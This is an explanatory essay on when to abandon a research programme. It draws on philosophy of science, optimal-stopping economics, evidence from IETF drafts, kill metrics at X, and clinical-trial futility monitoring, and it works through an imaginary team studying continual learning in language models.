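# When to Stop a Research Programme: Stopping Rules in AI and Neighbouring Sciences

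## What it means to stop a research programme

A research programme is a series of theories or methods, pursued over years, that share a central idea while the details change. Researchers, laboratories and funders regularly have to decide whether to continue a programme that keeps failing. Philosophers of science have asked when a scientist may reasonably hold on to a theory that has failed its tests. Mathematicians and economists have studied the related problem of how long it is worth searching for something that may not exist.

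In an imaginary case, eight researchers at a university laboratory have spent four years trying to build a language model that keeps learning after its training ends. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers normally fix once training is over. The team thinks that changing a few weights slightly while people use the model could store new knowledge without damaging the old. Every year the team has built a new version, and every year the altered model has done no better on later tasks than an unaltered copy. The grant runs out in six months. The team can apply for another four years, keep two people on the idea and move six to other work, or give it up.

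### Experiments, projects and programmes

An experiment tests one version of the method in one model on one set of tasks. A project is a planned group of experiments with a budget and an end date, such as the team's third-year attempt to choose the weights in a new way. The programme is everything the team and other laboratories have tried based on the team's central idea. Experiments and projects end more or less by themselves, when the data are in or the money has run out, but a programme does not, because somebody can propose another version after any failure.

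The standard vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he divided each theory in a programme into two parts. The hard core is the central idea, which members of the programme do not give up when a test fails. For the imaginary team, it is the claim that small changes to a few weights can store new knowledge. Auxiliary assumptions (Lakatos called them auxiliary hypotheses) are everything else a test relies on, in this case the size of the model, the rule for choosing weights, the tasks, and code that works as intended. A null result is a test in which the hoped-for effect or improvement did not appear. A run that crashed halfway is not a null result, because it tested nothing.

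A hard core on its own predicts very little. An astronomer cannot use Newton's laws of motion and gravitation to predict what he will see in the night sky until he adds the positions, masses and speeds of the heavenly bodies. Similarly, no test score follows from the team's central idea until somebody has picked a model, a rule and a set of tasks. When the score fails to improve, it follows only that something in this combination is wrong, and Lakatos thought that scientists were often right to blame the auxiliary assumptions. One of his examples was the theory of Copernicus. If the earth travels round the sun, the nearer stars ought to shift slightly against the farther ones in the course of a year. Copernicus published in 1543, and nobody detected the shift until 1838. The hard core was right, but the instruments had been too weak to detect the shift. This precedent is less encouraging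 than it looks, because astronomers had long since come to treat the earth's motion as established, and the imaginary team has no comparable support for its idea.

### Believing, working, funding, recommending

Stopping a research programme can mean several things. A researcher can stop believing its central idea or stop working on the programme. A funder can stop paying for it. A supervisor, a journal editor or anyone else with influence over other people's choices can stop recommending it.

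These can happen separately. A member of the imaginary team might leave for a better job, still convinced that the idea is right. The funder might find the idea as promising as ever but turn down the renewal because another proposal is cheaper. The team's leader might keep two people on the method while steering new doctoral students away from it, since failure is a greater risk for a student with three years to produce a thesis than for a professor with a permanent post.

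Lakatos thought that a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme (one whose changes only explain failures after the event, or whose new predictions keep failing), even after a rival had overtaken it. The scientist must not, however, deny its poor record. Lakatos also thought that editors should refuse such scientists' papers and research foundations should refuse them money, so they could carry on mostly in private. Barseghyan and Shaw (2017), in *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates*, point out that where research is expensive, refusing money makes the work virtually impossible. A theorist who needs only pen and paper could continue in private, but the imaginary team could not, because it needs a great deal of computing to train anything. If its funder decided to stop, the whole team would in practice have to stop too.

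### Acceptance and pursuit

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two contexts in which scientists judge a theory, and the distinction helps clarify what it means to stop a research programme. In the context of acceptance, they ask whether the evidence entitles them to treat the theory as if it were true. In the context of pursuit, they ask whether it deserves more work. Laudan was answering the charge that science is irrational because scientists sometimes take up theories with less support than the competition, or several incompatible theories at once. The charge fails if "taking up" a theory means working on it, because scientists can work on a theory without believing it.

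Barseghyan and Shaw add a third attitude, use. Electrical engineers use Ohm's law because it is simpler than Maxwell's equations. Physicists pursue string theory, but as a community they do not accept it and have no practical use for it. James Clerk Maxwell likewise developed his kinetic theory without accepting it. Barseghyan and Shaw define neglect as the opposite of pursuit. Nobody is working on a neglected idea, but this does not imply a judgement about whether the idea is true.

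Barseghyan and Shaw also apply the distinction between acceptance and pursuit to Lakatos's quarrel with his friend, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who complained that Lakatos's standards never tell a scientist when to quit. On their reading, Lakatos was asking which programme to accept, while Feyerabend was asking which ones a scientist may pursue. This reading is perhaps too simple. Lakatos's remark about editors and foundations is plainly advice about pursuit, as Barseghyan and Shaw concede, and in 1968 he described one kind of "acceptance" as a "certificate of testworthiness", which is much closer to what Laudan meant by pursuit. The distinction is still valid, whatever Lakatos had in mind.

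A person can rationally work on an idea that she thinks is probably false, because probability is only one of the things that bear on the choice. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) treats the decision to pursue an idea as an investment under uncertainty, in which a scientist weighs the value of the possible results, and the chance of getting them, against the time, effort and money required. A small chance of a very large gain can justify a moderate investment. The approach comes from Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who wrote in 1903 that checking hypotheses is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". Peirce dismissed a man who claimed to turn lead into gold, but he noticed that an improbable hypothesis sometimes deserves an early test, if the test is quick, because ruling it out lets scientists move on to others.

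Some research also teaches us something important whatever the result. Before physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn something important from the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider even if they didn't find the particle. If the imaginary team's fifth version fails, by contrast, the team will learn roughly what it learned from the fourth.

Duerr and Fischer distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is more worth pursuing than another idea that needs the same people and money. Teams in trouble tend to argue about whether their idea still has a chance, but a funder with a fixed budget has to compare ideas and may reject one that still has a fair chance. In Duerr and Fischer's account, competent scientists answer both questions by weighing considerations, which usually can't be reduced to a calculation. That is probably realistic,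 but it leaves a team that wants to continue plenty of room to decide in its own favour.

Laudan had proposed a firmer criterion, that it is rational to pursue a research tradition (his counterpart to a programme) if it solves problems faster than any of its rivals. The philosopher Barbara von Eckardt criticised this proposal in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), with the then-current controversy over cognitive science in mind. The proposal leaves a gap for a team with four null results, because it gives whoever is ahead a reason to continue but does not settle what anyone else should do.

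### Stopping too early and continuing too long

A team can stop too early and abandon an idea that would have succeeded with more work, or continue too long and spend years on one that was never going to work. Continuing too long wastes money and time that the team could have spent on something else. If the team stops too early, nobody benefits from the idea until someone else makes it work, which may never happen.

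Stopping a research programme too early is harder to recognise in hindsight than continuing too long, which leaves a record of grant reports, null results and spending. When the imaginary team closes down, its files will hold four versions and four null results whether the central idea is false or a fifth version would have worked. Without building the fifth version, the team can't know which.

People learn that a programme was stopped too early only if someone takes the idea up again, as researchers did with neural networks, or if evidence arrives from elsewhere. Lakatos's own circle produced a mistaken verdict, if not an actual stop. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating compared with its rival, which explained them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published figures showing that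 people scored far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not account for that, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the supposedly degenerating programme moved ahead of its rival. If nobody had compared the generations, Urbach's verdict might still look sound.

Known premature stops are a poor sample because they include only ideas that somebody later rescued. There must be others, though nobody can say how many, so the record understates how often researchers give up too soon. It is also biased in the other direction, because people retell the stories in which stubbornness succeeded and not the duller ones in which it failed. A researcher who argues from famous cases will therefore tend to overrate persistence.

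A team that drops an idea with one chance in fifty of success may have decided well on what it knew, even if the idea later succeeds. To judge a decision to stop, one has to know how likely success looked at the time and how far the failures should have lowered that estimate.

### How much a null result should change a belief

Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, gives the arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that an idea is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

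odds after the result = odds before the result × (probability of the result if the idea is right ÷ probability of the result if the idea is wrong)

Suppose the imaginary team began by giving its central idea a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). If the idea is wrong, every version will fail. If it is right, each version still has a 70% chance of failing, because some auxiliary assumption is likely to be wrong. Each null result multiplies the odds by 0.7. After the first, the odds are 0.175, a probability of about 15%. After the fourth, they are 0.06, a probability of a little under 6%.

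The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 70% chance that a correct idea fails a test. If the team had thought at the outset that this chance was only 10%, a single null result would have lowered the probability that the idea is correct from 20% to about 2%. The people who estimate this chance are usually the people running the programme, and after a failure they have an incentive to remember the test as unlikely to succeed even if the idea was right. The calculation also treats the four failures as independent. If one missing ingredient would have made all four versions fail even with the right hard core, the four failures together provide little more evidence than one.

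A hypothesis with a 6% probability of being true is far too unlikely to accept, but it may still be worth pursuing, depending on the resources another attempt would need and how valuable success would be.

### Two traditions

A stopping rule is a rule for deciding when to end work, given the results so far. Statisticians use the term more narrowly, for a rule about when to stop collecting data within a single study. They care about it because a researcher who checks the data repeatedly, and stops as soon as the result looks significant, will too often report effects that don't exist.

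For whole programmes, we can draw on two bodies of thought that address different questions. In the theory of optimal stopping, a branch of mathematics, a person typically pays for each further try, may quit at any point, and wants the best average return. To work out how long she should continue, the theorist needs a cost, a prize and a probability of success, which he lowers by Bayes's rule as failures come in. Lakatos asked whether the series of theories was still producing anything, and in particular whether the newer versions predicted unexpected facts that turned out to be true. For this he needed the programme's record, but no prices or probabilities. The two approaches can give different answers about the same work. A programme may predict new facts every year but cost more than they are worth, while another may have produced nothing for a decade but still cost little enough, with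 a large enough prize, to justify one person's time.

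## Calculating how long to continue

After four years, the imaginary team's central idea has a little under a 6% chance of being right. The team assumes that a fifth version has a 30% chance of working if the idea is right, so its overall chance of working is about 1.7%. Building it is justified only if success is worth more than about 59 times the cost. Economists have turned this comparison into a rule for how long to keep trying.

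### A model with four numbers

An approach is feasible if enough work on it would eventually succeed. The team currently gives its approach a probability p of being feasible (p₀ at the outset). If the approach is feasible, success arrives at random at a rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Work costs c a year. A success is worth R and ends the project.

Suppose the team has worked for t years without success. An infeasible approach was certain to give this result. A feasible one would have given it with probability e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. By Bayes's rule:

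odds after t years = (p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) × e^(−λt)

The odds fall for as long as success fails to arrive, and they fall faster if a feasible approach would have succeeded quickly.

Over the next short stretch of work, the expected return is pλR a year and the cost is c a year. The team should therefore continue while pλR is greater than c, and stop when the two are equal, at a probability of:

p* = c ÷ (λR)

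The belief threshold is the value of p, the probability of eventual success, below which further work costs more than it is expected to return. It is enough to compare costs and returns for the next stretch of work, because in this model another month without success can only lower p. If the next month is not worth its cost, no later month will be either.

The stopping time follows from setting the odds after t years equal to the odds at the threshold, p* ÷ (1 − p*), and solving for t (ln is the natural logarithm):

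T = (1/λ) × ln[ (p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) × ((1 − p*) ÷ p*) ]

Discounting future payoffs does not change the threshold. *Keeping Your Options Open* (Forand, 2015) uses the same model with a prize of 1, discounts later payoffs, and still finds that the experimenter should quit at a belief of c/λ. At that point, the team is comparing a cost and a chance of success that occur at the same time, so discounting reduces both equally.

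### A worked example

Let c be 1, so value is measured in years of the team's costs. The approach has an even chance of being feasible (p₀ = 0.5). If it is feasible, success takes four years on average (λ = 0.25) and is worth 40 years of costs (R = 40). The threshold is 1 ÷ (0.25 × 40) = 0.1, and the team should stop after 4 × ln 9, or 8.8 years. If the approach is feasible, the team has an eight in nine chance of succeeding by then. Its overall chance of success is 44%, and its expected gain after costs is about 11.6 years of costs.

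If the same people could instead do something else worth 1 a year, each year on the project costs 2, the threshold rises to 0.2, and the stopping time drops to 5.5 years. Two teams with the same idea, results and opinion of their chances can therefore both be right when one stops and the other continues, if their alternatives differ in value.

The money that the team has already spent does not appear in the formula. Past work matters only because it has lowered p.

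Changing λ has a less obvious effect. The other inputs below are the same as in the first case, with no alternative use of the team's time.

| Rate of success, λ | Average wait if feasible | Belief threshold | Stop after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.05 | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0.1 | 8.8 years |
| 0.125 | 8 years | 0.2 | 11.1 years |
| 0.075 | 13.3 years | 0.33 | 9.2 years |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.5 | do not start |

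If success normally takes eight years, four years without it are weak evidence against the approach, and a team should be more patient than it would be with a quicker one. But a slow approach also returns less for each year of work, so the team needs a higher probability that it works to justify continuing. As λ falls from 0.5, the weakness of the evidence matters more, and the stopping time lengthens to a peak of a little over eleven years, when the average wait is just under nine. As λ falls further, the poor return matters more and the stopping time shortens. At λ = 0.05, the first year's expected return equals its cost and every later year's is lower, so there is no reason to begin.

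"These things take time" is therefore a good argument for patience only when the expected return is well above the cost, and a team that uses it is also admitting that a year of its work is worth less.

### When the alternative is to look for something else

In the example, the team's other work had a steady and known value. More often, people who stop a project have to find a new one, which takes time and may also fail. McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018), in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, asked how long a firm should keep working on an uncertain project if its only alternative is to search for another.

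In the model, the best stopping time is earlier if new projects turn up quickly, because the firm will not be idle for long. It is also earlier if projects normally finish quickly, because a long wait is then a worse sign. It is later if the initial probability of success is higher.

A higher discount rate also makes it worth continuing for longer, although impatient people might be expected to quit sooner. The firm has to find a new project before it can work on it, so the reward from switching comes later than the reward from succeeding with the current project, and a higher discount rate reduces the later reward more.

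The firm should also wait longer if bad projects tend to fail visibly, because the project's survival so far is then some evidence that it is not hopeless.

In *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, an article for the business school's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, all three collaborators write that as long as a project's probability of success is below about 50%, the exact figure hardly affects the best time to stop. A researcher needs to know how fast she finds new projects and how fast she usually completes one. The probability presumably matters so little because a researcher in a difficult field faces poor odds on the replacement as well as on the current project, and lowering both barely changes the comparison between continuing and switching.

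This is helpful because researchers know much more about their own speed than about their chances of success. It would not apply to a team whose alternative is safe, routine work. In the worked example with no alternative use of time, lowering p₀ from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the stopping time from 8.8 to 3.2 years.

### Paying to find out

So far the team has learned only from whether it has succeeded. Many projects also produce intermediate results, and these can justify starting a project that otherwise looks like a loss.

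Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 20% chance of paying 30. Its expected value is 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4, so a funder who had to commit all the money at once should refuse. Now suppose a pilot costing 1 would show whether the project will pay. The funder would spend the 10 only if the pilot succeeded, and would otherwise lose 1. The expected value is now 0.2 × (30 − 10) − 1 = 3, even though the project itself is no better, because the funder can stop after the pilot.

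In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, the economists Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out the general rule for funding a project that has many stages and pays only at the end. Each stage costs money and reveals part of the eventual benefit, and the funder can stop at any point. In their oil field example, building a rig may have a negative expected value, but a seismographic test may still be worth buying because it costs little and removes much of the uncertainty.

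Let μ be the expected benefit at the end, C the expected cost of getting there, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, a measure of how widely it might vary. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit follows a bell curve and that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The funder should continue as long as:

C < the average of those values above μ, in a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

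If the funder could not review the project, it would need μ to be greater than C. With reviews, if C and σ are both 10, the rule allows the project to continue with an expected benefit of only about 3. If σ is 20, the project can continue with an expected benefit as low as −10. The cutoff falls below zero once σ is more than about 1.25 times C. A negative benefit might mean, for example, that a new technology would turn out worse than the one already in use, but the funder would stop the project before having to accept that outcome.

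The permission to continue despite a negative expected benefit is temporary, though. As the project nears its end, σ shrinks and the cutoff rises back towards zero, so a project that began below zero must produce better results than expected along the way, or the rule will end it. A funder should therefore not fund a second stage merely because the first was worth funding.

In this model, uncertainty about a project's benefit makes the project more attractive, because the funder can continue if the benefit looks good and stop if it looks poor. Uncertainty about its cost does not affect the decision, because the funder has already spent the money for one stage, whether more or less than expected, before deciding on the next.

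### Ranking several approaches

A team with several ideas has to choose which to work on first as well as when to stop. Weitzman solved one version of this problem in 1979. Imagine a set of closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown size. A person pays to open a box, can open as many as she likes, and keeps the best prize she finds. For each box, she calculates a reservation price, the value z at which the expected gain over z just equals the cost of opening:

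cost = average of (prize − z), counting it as zero when the prize is less than z

She opens the boxes in descending order of z and stops when she holds a prize larger than the z of every box still closed.

Suppose box A costs 1 to open and has a 50% chance of holding 10, while box B costs 1 and has a 10% chance of holding 40. A has the higher expected profit on its own, 4 against 3, but its reservation price is 8 and B's is 30, so she should open B first. If she finds the 40 in B, she can stop without opening A, whereas if she started with A and found the 10, it would still be worth paying to open B. Starting with B gives an expected profit of 6.6, and starting with A gives 6.5. The gain is small here, but the example shows why a sensible programme may try a long shot before a safer idea.

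Weitzman's rule suits approaches that a team can fully evaluate with a single payment. The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, covers approaches that a team can work on for a while, set aside and resume. Each approach has an index that depends only on its own prospects and record, and the team always works on the approach with the highest index. The index is the largest guaranteed income that would be worth giving up to work on the approach, if the team could return to the income at any time.

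Forand explains that when approaches follow the feasibility model and have the same λ, cost and prize, the Gittins rule becomes "stay with the winner", which means always working on the approach that currently has the highest probability of being feasible. Suppose the team in the worked example has a second idea with a 30% chance of being feasible, and that success with either idea would make the other unnecessary. The team should work only on the first idea until its probability falls from 50% to 30%, which takes 3.4 years. It should then divide its time equally between the two until both reach 10%, which takes another 10.8 years. The team therefore stops after about 14 years instead of 8.8. A team can sensibly drop an approach years before it drops the research programme.

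Forand notes that the index breaks down if switching between approaches costs money, if the approaches are related (so that the failure of one is evidence about another), or if the team can work on several at once. Dividing researchers across a whole field is a different problem.

### Evidence from internet standards

These models would be easier to test against a good record of abandoned research, but most studies of innovation start with published papers or issued patents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that writes the protocols the internet runs on, has such a record. Authors post every draft of a proposal to a public archive, then revise it, get it published or let it lapse. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) used this archive to estimate how fast teams learn whether their idea is good.

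The IETF published 24% of the 16,091 proposals in the dataset. Authors gave up on most of the others early. Almost 40% of proposals never had a second version, but once a proposal reached its fifth, the chance that its authors would abandon it at each further step was less than 10%. Published standards averaged more than nine versions, compared with about two for abandoned proposals.

The economists then fitted a model much like the feasibility model to the 14,444 proposals that either became standards or lapsed. A proposal is good if the IETF's members could reach a consensus on it. Each revision of a good proposal has a fixed chance of bringing that consensus, and a bad proposal never reaches it. A proposal's authors know these chances but not whether their proposal is good. The economists measured the value of success by how many times later US patents cited a standard. They searched for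 the starting probability that a proposal is good, the rate of learning and the revision costs that best explained when authors published and when they quit.

In the main estimate, 59% of proposals were good, and a good one had a 17% chance of a breakthrough at each revision. With those figures, five revisions without a breakthrough lower the probability that a proposal is good from 59% to about 36%. Only 31% of the good proposals reached publication, and authors abandoned the rest before finding out that they were good.

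In the model, authors make the best choice open to them at every step and still give up on more than two-thirds of the good ideas. A published standard drew only about 12 patent citations on average, while the first revision cost its authors the equivalent of about 2.35. At that ratio, it is often right to drop an idea that is more likely than not to be good.

Nobody observed which abandoned proposals were good, so the 59% and the 31% depend on the model. When Ganglmair and colleagues (2024) varied its assumptions in an online appendix, the estimated share of good proposals ranged from 45% to 72%, and the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 29%. "Good" also means acceptable to a committee, so a proposal that lapsed because two companies could not agree counts as bad, even if it was technically sound.

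Ganglmair and colleagues also simulated teams that misjudged their own ideas. Overconfident teams did much worse than pessimistic ones, because they went on revising hopeless proposals while the pessimists still caught many of the breakthroughs that came early. But which mistake does more harm depends on the prize: overconfidence when it is small, pessimism when it is large. In the worked example, where success is worth 40 years of costs, a team whose true chance is 50% has an expected gain of 11.6 years of costs if it judges that chance correctly. If it believes the chance is 80%, it works for 14.3 years and its expected gain falls to 10.3. If it believes the chance is 20%, it stops after 3.2 years and its expected gain falls to 8.4.

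The simulations also compared a subsidy for every revision with a prize for publication. For the same budget, the subsidy produced more citations, but part of it paid for further work on bad ideas. Unlike a subsidy, a prize becomes less of an incentive as authors lose hope of publishing. Small prizes therefore did better once the simulation included the authors' own costs. Ganglmair and colleagues (2025) conclude in the journal version that the better policy depends on how much the research benefits other people. Either way, a funder who pays for each year of work lowers c for the team, and so lowers the probability at which the team will want to stop.

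### Where the assumptions fail

The basic model treats λ as known, but a team exploring something new rarely knows how long success should take. This uncertainty can mean that the team should stop sooner. Suppose that, if the approach in the worked example is feasible, it is equally likely to be fast (λ = 0.25) or slow (λ = 0.05). A team certain that λ was 0.15, the average of the two rates, should work for 10.7 years, whereas the uncertain team should stop after about 7.7. By then the uncertain team still gives the approach a 29% chance of being feasible, but if it is feasible, it is probably slow, and a slow approach was never worth the money. So a team can be right to stop work on an idea that it thinks has a fair chance of succeeding eventually.

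Uncertainty about λ also undermines the assumption that a team never needs to return to an abandoned approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who can spend effort thinking of new approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed, without knowing whether the problem itself is easy or hard. A failure may mean that the approach is flawed, in which case she should try another, or that the problem is hard, in which case even a valid approach would have needed longer. Wu shows that the person should alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, and should work more and more on her existing approaches before adding another. If she knew how hard the problem was, she would never return to an abandoned approach.

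Returning to a project is possible only if someone has kept the option open, which can cost money for equipment and skilled staff. Forand gives an example with two projects and three attempts to divide between them. A good project succeeds in 40% of attempts, an attempt costs 6% of the prize, and keeping an idle project open costs 1.5% of the prize each time. The more promising project has a 45% chance of being good, which drops to 33% after one failure and 23% after two. If the other project's chance is between 23% and 29%, the best plan is to discard it immediately. Between 29% and 32%, the experimenter should keep it in reserve for the last attempt. Between 32% and 33%, she should try it once, before the more promising project, and discard it if it fails. This is a cheap way to avoid paying to keep it in reserve, though it would look like a mistake to an outsider.

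A team may also get better at the work. In the feasibility model a failed year only lowers p, but a real team may spend that year building tools that raise λ. Suppose λ is 0.05 for two years and 0.25 after that. The project is worth about 10, nearly as much as one that starts at the higher rate, but under the basic rule the team would not start, because the first year just breaks even and the second does worse. The argument for continuing because the team will improve is legitimate, but any team that wants more time can make it. A team that relies on it should be able to point to something it can do this year that it could not do last year.

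Partial progress raises a similar problem. Roberts and Weitzman allow belief to rise as well as fall, but they assume that news comes in small pieces and that the funder knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove. They exclude sudden breakthroughs, which are the only kind of news in the feasibility model. Most research programmes produce both gradual news and sudden breakthroughs, and no simple formula covers the two together.

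### What survives rough numbers

Nobody can measure R for an idea that has not worked yet, and estimates of p₀ and λ are often little better than guesses. Some of the results depend on these numbers much less than others do.

In the worked example, the best stopping time is 8.8 years, with an expected gain of 11.6. Stopping after six years gives an expected gain of 11.0, and stopping after twelve gives 11.1. Stopping a few years early or late makes little difference, so there is little point in refining the inputs to find the exact year. Larger errors matter more. A team that never starts forgoes the whole 11.6, and so does one that works for 36 years, because by then the costs have used up everything it could expect to win.

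The stopping time grows only with the logarithm of the prize, R. Doubling R from 40 to 80 adds about three years, and raising it from 40 to 4,000 roughly triples the work, to 27.6 years. An enormous prize is therefore a weaker argument for continuing than it sounds, provided that a feasible approach would have succeeded within a few years. If the team isn't sure of that, an enormous prize makes even a very slow approach worth pursuing, and the logarithmic limit no longer holds. A funder would learn more by asking the team how long success should take if the idea is right than by asking how much it would be worth.

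## Setting stopping conditions in advance

Estimates of cost, prize and speed suggest how long a team should continue, but the team usually decides, years later, whether the work has gone well enough to go on. A stopping condition is a specific result, date or cost, written down beforehand, that will end or shrink a programme. Hannun (2016), in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, explains why a team should write it early. At the start, people have spent little money and are not very emotionally invested. Later, there is always a slim chance that a breakthrough is near, which tempts them to continue long after success has become unlikely.

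Kathy Hannun led Project Foghorn at X, the laboratory that Google's parent company runs for ambitious inventions. Her team wanted to make liquid fuel from carbon dioxide and hydrogen drawn from seawater. X asks each team to agree on "kill metrics" when a project starts, and Foghorn's was a production cost of $5 for the equivalent of a gallon of gasoline, within five years. The team started from a pump price of $8, which would have been competitive in expensive markets such as Scandinavia, and subtracted $3 for distribution, marketing and profit.

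The team made fuel, but it spent half its effort on estimating costs, with help from an engineer who had built cost models for oil refineries and remembered items such as maintenance and taxes. According to Greentech Media's *How Google is using moonshots to solve climate change*, the team first expected a cost of $5 to $6 a gallon, but after two years its estimate was closer to $15. Gasoline had meanwhile fallen to about $3. Hannun ended the project then, three years before the deadline, because the team could already predict that it would miss the target.

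### What a condition contains

A usable condition identifies the claim under test, the measurement, the threshold, the date or budget, who judges the result, and what will happen afterwards. It also helps to record the reason for the threshold. Foghorn's $5 threshold came from a pump price, so when gasoline became cheaper, it was clear that fuel meeting the threshold might still be too expensive to sell.

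The imaginary team, with six months left on its grant and a fifth version to test, might write this:

| Part | The team's condition |
|---|---|
| Claim | Changing a few of a model's weights during use makes it better at later tasks. |
| Measurement | The altered model and an unaltered copy each attempt the same 2,000 new tasks. The copy may read saved notes from earlier sessions. Some tasks need only old knowledge, so a model that has lost it will score worse. |
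| Threshold | The altered model solves at least 3 percentage points more of the tasks. |
| Limit | Six months, and the computing already in the budget. |
| Judge | A researcher from another group, who writes the tasks, keeps them secret and does the scoring. |
| If it fails | Six people move to other work. Two spend three months writing up all five versions and storing the code and data, and then they move too. |
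| If it passes | The judge repeats the test on 2,000 fresh tasks. If the model passes again, the team applies for another four years. |
| Extension | One, of two months, and only if a technical fault prevented a proper test. |

If this condition is met, the team shelves the programme, stopping active work but keeping the records, skills and conditions needed to restart. It could instead have chosen to end the work or shrink it to two people. The team should make that choice before it sees the result, because afterwards almost everyone will have a reason to prefer the mildest option.

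The comparison includes saved notes because they are the simplest alternative to the team's method. If the altered model beats only a copy with no record of earlier sessions, the team has shown that remembering helps, which nobody doubted.

The team has to choose the threshold and the number of tasks together. Suppose the copy solves 60% of the tasks. With 2,000 tasks, a method that really adds 5 points will reach the 3-point threshold about nine times in ten, and a useless method will reach it by luck about one time in forty. With only 200 tasks, the team would have to raise the threshold to between 9 and 10 points to keep lucky passes equally rare. A method that really added 5 points would then fail more than four times in five, so the team would learn very little from a failure.

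If the fifth version passes once, that is more likely to be luck than success. On the team's own estimates, the version has about a 1.7% chance of working. Of 1,000 versions with that chance, 17 would work and about 15 of those would pass, but about 25 of the 983 that did not work would also pass. A second pass on fresh tasks would raise the probability that the version works to about 96%, so the team should not apply for more money after only one pass.

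### Testing the part most likely to fail

A team that starts with the easy parts of a project can work for years before it reaches its stopping condition. In *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016), Astro Teller, who runs X, imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He thinks the team should work on training the monkey before spending any time on the pedestal. People build the pedestal first anyway, because their boss will eventually ask for an update, and a finished pedestal makes a better impression than a list of failed training methods. For Foghorn, the chemistry was the easy part and the cost of the fuel was the hard part.

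The best order follows from a short calculation. Suppose that all the parts must work, that the team can try each part once, and that one part's success tells it nothing about another's. The order then has no effect on the chance that the whole project succeeds. It affects only how much the team spends before it discovers a failure. Let part A cost c_A and fail with probability f_A, and likewise for part B. The team always pays for the first part, and pays for the second only if the first works:

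expected cost with A first = c_A + (1 − f_A) × c_B

expected cost with B first = c_B + (1 − f_B) × c_A

Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when:

f_A ÷ c_A > f_B ÷ c_B

The team should therefore start with the part with the highest probability of failure per unit of cost. The same rule holds for any number of parts. If two neighbouring parts are in the wrong order, swapping them saves money and leaves the expected cost of the others unchanged, so the team can keep swapping until the parts run from the highest ratio to the lowest.

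Suppose the monkey costs 4 to train and has a 20% chance of learning, the pedestal costs 1 and has a 90% chance of standing up, and the team stops if the first part fails. Starting with the monkey costs 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 on average, and starting with the pedestal costs 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so Teller is right to start with the monkey. If the pedestal costs only 0.25, the averages are 4.05 and 3.85, and the team should build the pedestal first. The two orders have equal expected costs when the pedestal costs 0.5. So a quick, cheap check can be worth doing before the hardest part, even if the check will probably succeed.

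Weitzman's rule for boxes favours a long shot with a large prize because one good box is enough, but this rule applies where one failure ruins everything.

Sometimes a team can't test the hardest part of a project without first building some of the easier parts. Reddy describes this difficulty in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, about his group's work on speech understanding systems at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s. The designers faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which made between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The choices affected one another, so the group could not judge any of them outside a complete working system. It built a series of "throw-away" systems, each of which deliberately neglected some parts of the problem so that the group could learn about another. Rough versions of the easier parts take less work, so a team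 can test the hard part early.

### Stopping a test halfway

A team that sets a condition with a date must still decide what to do if the results look poor before then. Clinical trial statisticians have worked out the most exact answer. A trial may enrol thousands of patients over several years, and a monitoring board reviews the data along the way. If the drug is doing badly, the board can stop the trial for futility, meaning that continuing is unlikely to produce a useful result.

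The usual tool is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. The data so far give a score, Z, which is the measured benefit divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance variation in the measurement). The trial succeeds if the final Z is above 1.96. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula:

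conditional power = Φ[ (√t × Z + θ × (1 − t) − 1.96) ÷ √(1 − t) ]

Here t is the fraction of the data already collected, θ is the expected final score if the assumption about the drug is right, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose researchers designed a trial to have a 90% chance of success if the drug works as well as they hope, which makes θ 3.24. Halfway through, Z is 0.5. The first half of the data contributes √0.5 × 0.5, or 0.35, to the final score. If the drug works as well as hoped, the second half will add 1.62 on average, for a total of 1.97. This is almost exactly the score needed for success, so the trial has a 51% chance of succeeding. If the second half continues the trend of the first, the expected total is 0.71 and the chance of success is about 4%.

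The imaginary team would be in this position if the altered model was about 1.1 points ahead after the team had scored 1,000 of its 2,000 tasks. The team's leader could say that the test still had an even chance of passing, and the funder could say from the same data that it was almost certain to fail, because they would be making different assumptions about the remaining tasks.

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend basing the main calculation on the effect the designers originally assumed, because the trend in early data is unstable. Suppose a board looks at the data six times and stops whenever conditional power under the current trend is below 20%. The chance of detecting a drug that works as hoped then falls from 90% to 69%. If the board uses the original assumption instead, the chance stays above 87% however often it looks.

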